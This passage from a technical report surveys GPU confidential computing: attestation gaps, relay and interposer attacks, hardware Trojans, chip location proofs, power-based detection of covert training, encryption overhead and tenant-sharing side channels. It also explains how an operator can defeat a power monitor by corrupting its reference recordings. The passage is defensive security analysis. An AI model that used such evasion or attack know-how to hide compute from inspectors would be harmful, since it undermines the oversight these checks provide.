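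Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer processors, which can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode probably wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which reads memory without changing it. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

NVIDIA's white paper says confidential mode should stop an attacker who records traffic on the connections to main memory. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU for that protection, and the replies above show that the CPU makers exclude it. A customer who read only NVIDIA's threat model would expect more protection than the whole system provides.

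The lasting fix requires new CPUs whose memory encryption produces different ciphertext with every write. Until those are in use, the customer needs to know that somebody trustworthy controls physical access to the machine.

### Tying a report to an operator

In a relay attack, an attacker presents a genuine report from one machine as if it came from another. For example, a thief could run the developer's software on a server at home, where they can attach an interposer, and claim that the server belongs to a reputable cloud provider. Ordinary attestation can't disprove this, because the report shows what is running but not who controls the machine.

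Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a fix that uses the unique identifier in each CPU. The organisation that runs the server reads this identifier from the vendor's signed evidence and issues its own certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier first checks the CPU's report as usual. It then checks that

ID in the CPU's evidence = ID in the organisation's certificate

This works even if the thief has extracted the attestation key from the server at home. The vendor's certificate ties that key to the CPU it came from, so a forged report still leads to an identifier the organisation never signed. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the vendor, such as when it sells a server.

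In tests of a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds with Intel's technologies. Tests for Arm processors used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available. The table compares TEE Anchor with similar proposals, as Sakurai describes them.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD processors only; not meant for other organisations |
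| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | Adds that component's flaws; its reports take 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations with a shared register of machines and locations | Costly registration and a majority vote for each addition |
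| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

These measures help against a thief with a server at home, but much less against the company that runs the data centre. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's machines. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for planting an interposer. If the developer distrusts the cloud provider, the provider's own certificate adds nothing, and an independent party would have to inspect and guard the servers.

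TEE Anchor covers CPUs but not GPUs. It should still make GPU relays harder, because a guarded CPU running approved software can check the GPU attached to it. A list of approved GPUs wouldn't prevent relays by itself, since an attacker could rent a listed GPU and relay its report.

### Proving where a chip is

Governments also want to know where chips are, so that they can enforce export controls. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

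NVIDIA's current attestation doesn't show where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a method that ordinary tenants could use, even on consumer Blackwell cards, without an NVIDIA key or special hardware. The tenant times the GPU's memory accesses, uses small differences between chips as a fingerprint, and ties it to a location on the network.

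Network location is weaker evidence of where a chip is than a physical inspection, because traffic can pass through an intermediate machine. Timing the chip's reply can limit how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. This works only if the chip itself sends the reply, using a key that nobody can copy to a machine nearer the verifier.

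### Silicon that differs from its design

Attestation also assumes that the manufacturer built the chip as its designers intended, without a hardware Trojan, which is a hidden, malicious change to the chip's circuits. According to Bellemare, somebody who designs one block of the chip could insert one by adding a secret function, or the factory could insert one by changing the design during production.

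Suppose a hardware Trojan in a GPU copies the session keys to unprotected memory whenever a particular 64-bit number appears in the data. The GPU would still pass attestation, because its firmware hash matches that of an unmodified chip and its signature is backed by a genuine certificate. The chip calculates the hash itself, so a more complex Trojan could run altered firmware and still report the expected hash. Random testing is unlikely to find the trigger, since trying every 64-bit number at a billion attempts per second would take about 585 years.

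Someone could also tamper with the hardware after the chip leaves the factory, by replacing a part on the circuit board or fitting an interposer before delivery, without changing the GPU's firmware. Security depends on other suppliers too. Gu and colleagues report that on some boards a separate Microchip controller starts first and checks the GPU's earliest firmware.

Customers could have more confidence if independent laboratories used microscopes or infrared imaging to compare samples of finished chips with their designs. However, NVIDIA doesn't publish its designs, so outsiders have nothing to compare the images with. Bellemare therefore wants open hardware designs, but his paper is a research agenda and doesn't describe a finished chip. Inspecting some chips is also weak evidence about the rest. For most customers, an interposer is the more urgent concern, because it costs less than 50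 euros and doesn't require access to a chip's design or factory.

### Checking the work from outside

A software measurement is exact, but it depends on the machine reporting it accurately, and it doesn't always show what the program does. This is a problem for a regulator who suspects that a company is secretly training a model on GPUs it has declared for answering prompts, because the company controls the machines and may be forging the reports. A sensor on the power cable avoids this problem because its readings don't pass through the company's chips.

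*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of whether a current probe on one H200 could reveal training. The detector learned from current recorded while the GPU was idle, reading prompts and generating replies, with no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that the researcher had tried to disguise. It also flagged 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was only generating replies.

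Running continuously, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared work, after a median of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of reply generation, too little to establish a reliable false-alarm rate. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 114 an hour across 1,000 GPUs.

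The operator can defeat the detector by corrupting its reference recordings. The detector sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a reference recording score above it. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to a recording of 340 windows. The added windows were just over 5% of the new total, so the threshold rose to the level of the training scores. The detector then missed all of the best-disguised training and raised no extra alarms. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test with undisguised training would have suggested that it worked. Inspectors therefore have to witness the reference recordings being made and test the detector with well-disguised training.

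The experiment used one small model on one GPU, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. An earlier study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), used labelled examples instead and separated training, answering prompts and non-AI work on an H200 with 97% accuracy. Kimpson reports that detection in that study fell to between 48% and 88% for one disguised form of training, although a second test raised it to at least 98%. His own recordings don't include that disguise.

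Measuring how much hidden work took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. They express it as β, a fraction of what the GPU could do at full capacity in the declared number format. Leaving out uncertainty about idle power, the limit is

β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and γ × (1 − h)

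Here h is the share of capacity the declared work uses. The declared work takes between r_low and r_high units of energy per operation, and hidden work takes at least r_hidden. The hidden work's number format runs γ times as fast as the declared work's. Suppose the declared work uses half the GPU's capacity and takes 1 to 1.5 units per operation, while hidden work takes 0.5 and runs twice as fast. The energy limit is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5 and the capacity limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The lower limit applies, so the operator could hide work equal to half the GPU's capacity.

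On A100 GPUs, β was 1.16 in the worst case. A schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide at least 0.41. When the verifier could impose the strictest conditions, including rerunning the declared work, β fell to 0.059. These results don't contradict the H200 detector's success, because that detector uses the detailed pattern of the current instead of total energy and hasn't been tested against an operator who adapts to it.

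### Execution signatures

ShadowScope checks a running program for tampering. It records the GPU's performance counters during trusted runs, then compares later runs with those recordings. Small marker kernels show where each part of the program begins and ends, so ShadowScope can check each part separately. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

| Attack | Share of attacks detected | False alarms on normal runs |
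|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping parts of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down other programs | 100% | 4% |

These figures are averages over several programs. For one sorting program, ShadowScope missed 13% of buffer overflows and raised false alarms on 25% of normal runs, because the program's kernels finished before the counters could take enough readings. Almusaddar and colleagues also found that other programs on the GPU made the recordings less similar, which could cause more false alarms.

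ShadowScope depends on the GPU's performance counters being trustworthy, whereas a power probe doesn't rely on the GPU to report anything. ShadowScope also can't currently protect a model in confidential mode, because that mode turns the counters off. Almusaddar and colleagues propose a hardware version with an average slowdown of 4.6%, but it would need a new chip design.

None of these tools would detect every theft. Someone who copies the weights from the CPU's memory with an interposer doesn't have to run anything on the GPU, so the theft may not change the GPU's power draw or counters.

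### What is proved, assumed and untouched

"Proved" in the table means that a complete, correctly performed check establishes the claim, as long as the assumptions in the table also hold.

| Claim | Status | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key belongs to a GPU that NVIDIA certified | Proved | A list of individual GPUs recorded on delivery |
| The GPU's firmware and settings match accepted values | Proved | The developer's own list of tested versions |
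| The GPU signed the report recently | Proved | Repeated checks, especially after a reset |
| NVIDIA's keys and reference values are sound | Assumed | Independent copies of known-good hashes |
| The firmware has no exploitable flaws | Assumed | Source-code audits and a strict minimum version |
| The CPU's report is honest | Assumed | Memory encryption that changes with every write; guarded machines |
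| The GPU that signed is the one in use | Assumed | An honest CPU whose approved software checks the attached GPU |
| The silicon matches its design | Assumed | Published designs and independent imaging of samples |
| Programs and data in GPU memory are unchanged | Untouched | Memory integrity checks and monitoring while programs run |
| A trustworthy organisation controls the machine | Untouched | Certificates such as TEE Anchor's, plus inspections |
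| The machine is in a particular place | Untouched | Location checks tied to a key in the chip |
| The GPU does only the declared work | Untouched | Power measurements with witnessed reference recordings |
| Timing and other side channels reveal nothing | Untouched | Separate hardware and constant activity patterns |

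## What protection costs and which workloads may share

Confidential mode slows some work down because it encrypts data, and it requires the customer to rent at least one whole GPU, however little of it they use. For many customers, the unused part of the GPU costs far more than the slowdown.

### How much confidential mode slows a GPU

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published measurements for Blackwell GPUs. They ran the same models with confidential mode on and off, on one server with Intel processors and eight B200s. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they published high ones too.

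| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on four GPUs, long replies | 1.5% |
| The same on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same on eight GPUs, replies of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Serving Qwen2.5 (72 billion) on one GPU, patched SGLang | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving Qwen3 (8 billion) on one GPU, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
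| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs | 11–13% |
| Training the 41-billion model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The serving figures are losses in tokens per second, and the training figures are extra time per step. Calculations inside the GPU ran at almost full speed, and confidential mode used only 0.7 GB of the B200's 183 GB of usable memory. The delays came from communication between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

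A server launches many kernels to produce each token, and confidential mode encrypts every launch command. This raised the cost of a launch from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. If a step takes T microseconds without encryption and needs n launches, the share of speed lost is roughly

12n / (T + 12n)

For a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM, n was about 185 launches and T about 4,500 microseconds, which gives a loss of 33%, matching the measured value. With the same number of launches in a step of 50,000 microseconds, the loss would be 4%, so the loss is smaller for long computations. Developers can also reduce n by recording a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then starts with a single command.

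The loss of 34–39% has a different cause. After each step, the server copies the new token to the CPU, and the GPU normally starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the copy blocks the server, so the GPU waits. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. Serving software didn't yet include this patch as standard, so a customer who installs an ordinary release may conclude that the hardware is slow.

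Small transfers are inefficient because each one needs a fixed amount of set-up work. Pieces of 4 kilobytes crossed the PCIe link at 0.13 gigabytes per second, compared with 9.64 for pieces of 64 megabytes. Even large transfers are much slower in confidential mode, because only about one CPU core encrypts data for each GPU at a time. In one test, copying to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, while other tests reached about 10. A 140-gigabyte model (70 billion parameters at 16 bits each) would cross the link in about 3 seconds normally and in 14 to 40 seconds in confidential mode.

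This delay matters little for a server that loads its model once in the morning, but it slows one that keeps swapping models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that took turns serving three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning the mode on cut throughput by about 31% to 41%. While a model was answering requests, its speed was the same in both modes.

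Encrypting NVLink slows training because GPUs that train one model together exchange data at every step. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18% and made small writes take about four times as long. GPUs also exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt, so inference slows most when the reply is short.

Studies of Hopper found a similar pattern. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4.4% to 7.5% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on an H100, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) confirms that trend on the H200. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported a loss of 6.9% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on an H100 and almost none for the 70-billion version. The smaller model's first token arrived 19% later. Most inference still runs without confidential mode, which Jain and colleagues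 attribute to a latency overhead of 10% to 20%. The newer measurements suggest that careful configuration can bring the overhead well below that range.

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 inside Intel's CPU trusted execution environments, on hardware that Intel supplied. On one processor, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. With two processors, throughput or latency worsened by 12% to 24% under TDX, and by up to 230% under the older SGX, partly because the drivers placed data in the wrong processor's memory. For small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, but the CPU lost this advantage at batches of 128.

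### How much capacity sharing recovers

Many GPUs do little work while reserved for a single job. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 A100s at a university for ten days in autumn 2024. On average, 29% of compute capacity and 16% of GPU memory were in use. Half of the jobs kept less than 5% of the compute units busy, yet the median job that asked for a single GPU waited almost two hours in the queue. NVIDIA's usual monitoring command can hide this, because it may report 100% utilisation when a program uses only one of an A100's 108 compute units.

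These figures are not unusual for research clusters. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that another university's 219 GPUs averaged 19.8% compute use over one week, and cites 25% to 52% for production clusters. *Harvest* (2026) cites a cloud inference cluster that used 43% of its GPU memory on average, but also a cluster for developing language models where half the GPUs used more than 75%. At 29% utilisation, a customer pays for about 3.4 GPU-hours for each GPU-hour of computing. That loss is far larger than the few per cent that encryption takes from a well-configured server.

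Vendors report large gains from fractional allocation. NVIDIA and the cloud provider Nebius limited Llama 3.1 8B to half of each H100's memory, and it kept 77% of its throughput and 86% of its simultaneous users. Two models of that size on each GPU served 17,792 users in total, compared with 9,934 for one model per GPU, although performance suffered more once over half of the cluster was busy. The model fills only about 16 gigabytes, so these results don't apply to models that need a whole GPU's memory.

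*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger saving at Alibaba Cloud. Most of the models on its marketplace were rarely in demand, and 17.7% of the GPUs served only 1.35% of the requests. The system lets several models share a GPU and swaps them in and out between tokens. For 47 models, it cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213. Customers of this service only send prompts, so they can't run the spy programs described earlier on its GPUs.

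Confidential mode would make this kind of pooling much harder. The average model on Alibaba's marketplace is 25 gigabytes and would take 2.5 to 7 seconds to load at the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s, while Aegaeon's swaps take less than a second.

Better scheduling could recover some capacity without putting unrelated customers on the same GPU. About 80% of the jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied requested far too much or too little time, which makes scheduling hard. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites an Alibaba study in which the main waste was whole GPUs sitting idle across many machines, while leftover fractions of GPUs were now a minor problem. Sharing can't help when a GPU is idle because its server has no free CPUs.

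### What each kind of defence removes

An operator who does let tenants share can choose among several kinds of defence against timing leaks.

| Defence | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate placement | Contention in every part the tenants no longer share | Main memory, if only the GPUs are separate | All the capacity a tenant leaves unused |
| Fixed time shares | Signals from the length of a neighbour's turn | Traces in the L2 cache and TLB | Time that an idle tenant can't give up |
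| Hardware partitioning (MIG) | Competition for compute units, L2 cache and memory bandwidth | The TLB on the A100, kernel launches on the H100, the driver, PCIe | Partitions that stand idle |
| Padding | Differences in the activity it covers | Anything it doesn't cover, such as how long the work lasts | Constant activity at the highest level |
| Noise | Clear signals in a single measurement | Signals that survive averaging | Extra traffic or delay |
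| Restricted timers and telemetry | The most convenient clocks and counters | Other clocks | Harder tuning, fault-finding and attack detection |

Separate placement is the most reliable protection because it doesn't depend on predicting what a spy will measure. Its cost depends on how busy the tenant is. A company whose model server keeps a GPU occupied all day pays almost nothing extra for exclusive use.

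Hardware partitioning with MIG can be faster than time slicing. In NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, a voice application ran its speech recognition and speech synthesis on one shared A100 and its language model on another. It handled about 1.00 requests per second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time slicing. MIG loses this advantage when one partition is idle, because the neighbouring partition can't use the idle compute units.

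Noise is a weaker defence than padding. If the noise is random, averaging k measurements reduces it by a factor of √k. A spy facing ten times as much noise therefore needs 100 times as many measurements, which is feasible against a model that runs for weeks. Padding can add little overhead when the resource is mostly idle. Jain and colleagues filled the spare capacity of the PCIe link with dummy transfers and found no measurable delay in a model's replies. A model that streams its weights across the link would leave less spare capacity for padding.

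According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode disables CUDA's event timing to prevent timing side channels. Serving software that used this timing to pick the fastest kernels then chose badly. They fixed this by reading a different clock on the GPU that is still available, though a spy program could presumably read it too.

### What the large clouds say about sharing

AWS's clearest promise is about CPUs. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that customers' virtual machines never share L1 or L2 caches, or threads on the same CPU complex. The promise doesn't mention GPU caches or the memory controller, through which Song and colleagues timed a neighbour's GPU.

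For most of its history, AWS rented out whole GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* describes L4 GPUs in passthrough, and its *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) announced the first AWS machines with partitioned GPUs, as small as one-eighth of an L4. A customer with sensitive work on a partitioned GPU should ask AWS in writing who can rent the rest of it.

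Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* covers containers in its managed Kubernetes service and describes the isolation under both time-sharing and MPS as software-level. A business that runs its own customers' programs in such a cluster therefore decides for itself which customers may share a GPU. Google's rules for separating its customers from one another don't help if the business puts two of its own customers on one GPU.

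Customers can also pay for a physical server of their own, such as the Dedicated Hosts described in AWS's *Host and Instance Features*. This stops other customers, but not the provider, from spying through main memory. AWS says its design gives its operators no way to reach data that customers send to a GPU. That is a promise about AWS's own system, whereas a confidential GPU produces evidence, backed by NVIDIA's keys, that a customer can check.

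### Are the leaks too coarse to matter?

Operators have a reasonable argument for keeping tenants on shared hardware, and NVIDIA has made parts of it in reply to researchers. The timing experiments revealed little more than a model's name or the length of its replies, often under conditions that favoured the attacker. The most valuable models seldom share servers anyway. Jain and colleagues point out that large language models usually occupy whole servers because of their size. Giving everybody else dedicated hardware would leave most of its capacity idle to hide information that few people want.

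Researchers reply that even coarse information can do harm, for example when the choice of model reveals that a patient's question was about cancer. They also point out that attacks improve, as when the GPUThor Rowhammer attack got past the error correction NVIDIA had recommended.

The disagreement is easier to judge with the two costs side by side. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of a GPU costs $500 a month and a whole one $2,000. Moving to a whole GPU is worthwhile if

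p × L > $1,500

where p is the monthly probability of a leak that the move would prevent, and L is the loss if it happens. If learning the length of replies would cost the customer $1,000, the move isn't worthwhile even if the leak is certain. If a neighbour could break out of a container and copy records worth $1 million, a probability of 0.15% a month is enough.

The operators are therefore right that the known timing leaks alone rarely justify dedicated hardware. But sharing also exposes a customer to container escapes and Rowhammer, which can do more than leak coarse information. The decision to share should depend mainly on what a neighbour could do with the customer's data if they could read all of it.

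### A hospital's prompts

The hospital sends patients' records to a language model on a rented server. It needs to plan for attacks by the cloud provider's administrators, an intruder who has taken over the host, and other users of the model server.

The hospital should rent a whole GPU in confidential mode and serve only its own staff from it. Departments can share the GPU through one model server, which recovers some of the idle capacity, but each department should have its own KV cache. With the patched software, the speed penalty should be small. If the model is small and only a few doctors use it at a time, a confidential virtual machine on a single CPU may be cheaper.

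The attestation policy should cover both the CPU and the GPU, set a minimum firmware version, reject DevTools mode and accept only the hash of the approved serving software. The hospital, or someone independent of the cloud provider, should run the attestation service.

The provider may still be able to infer the length of replies from the encrypted traffic. The server could make this harder by returning replies in fixed-size blocks at fixed intervals, but the chat would seem slower. A technician with an interposer could defeat the CPU's protection, and a thief with a doctor's password could ask the model questions. The hospital also depends on the serving software not to log prompts.

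### A laboratory's unreleased weights

The laboratory has to plan for a foreign state, a bribed employee and anyone who can reach the machines. A stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled, so the laboratory should not share GPUs or servers with outsiders. Without outsiders on the same hardware, a tampered library also has no neighbour to send a key to through a covert channel.

Confidential mode is a sensible extra layer when the laboratory serves the model, since it slows Blackwell GPUs by only a few per cent. Training is harder to protect this way. A 13% slowdown, measured on a single server, adds about four days to a 30-day run. Large runs use many servers, and confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure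 training across servers. Until direct, encrypted connections are available, the laboratory may have to train without confidential mode in a building it guards itself.

For serving, the laboratory should run its own key broker and keep its own list of tested firmware hashes. The broker's policy should name each GPU by the identity recorded on delivery, require the expected number of devices, and change only with two people's approval. A GPU that fails these checks should get no key, even if this takes the model offline.

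The largest remaining risk comes from people who already have access. An engineer who may load the weights can pass every hardware check, so the laboratory also needs limits on outgoing data. Scattering the weights across GPU memory, as Jain and colleagues propose, would add little overhead, since it took 1.5 to 3 seconds at start-up and caused no measurable delay afterwards.

### A student's training job

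When a student trains a small image classifier on public data on a university cluster, another user sharing the GPU could recognise the model's design, but that design is public too. The student is more likely to have problems with another user who uses up the memory or crashes the GPU, or with a long wait in the queue.

A MIG partition suits this job. Three-quarters of the single-GPU jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied used less than 20% of the compute units on average and never more than 20% of the memory. On an 80-gigabyte A100, 20% of the memory is 16 gigabytes, so such a job would fit in a partition with two of the seven compute slices and 20 gigabytes. One GPU can hold three of these partitions. Some jobs would take longer because they need the whole chip in short bursts, but students might spend less time queuing. A student running several small experiments at once can put them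 in one partition with MPS, since the experiments don't need protection from each other.

The student doesn't need an attestation policy, because they already trust the university to run the host, and a partition can't sign a report of its own. The university should keep the driver and container toolkit up to date, leave ECC and the IOMMU on, and watch for memory errors.

A flaw in the container toolkit could still let a neighbour take over the host, so the student shouldn't leave long-lived passwords or cloud credentials in the container. Regular checkpoints limit the work lost in a crash. If the student switched to patients' scans, the job should move from the partition to a whole GPU with the hospital's protections.
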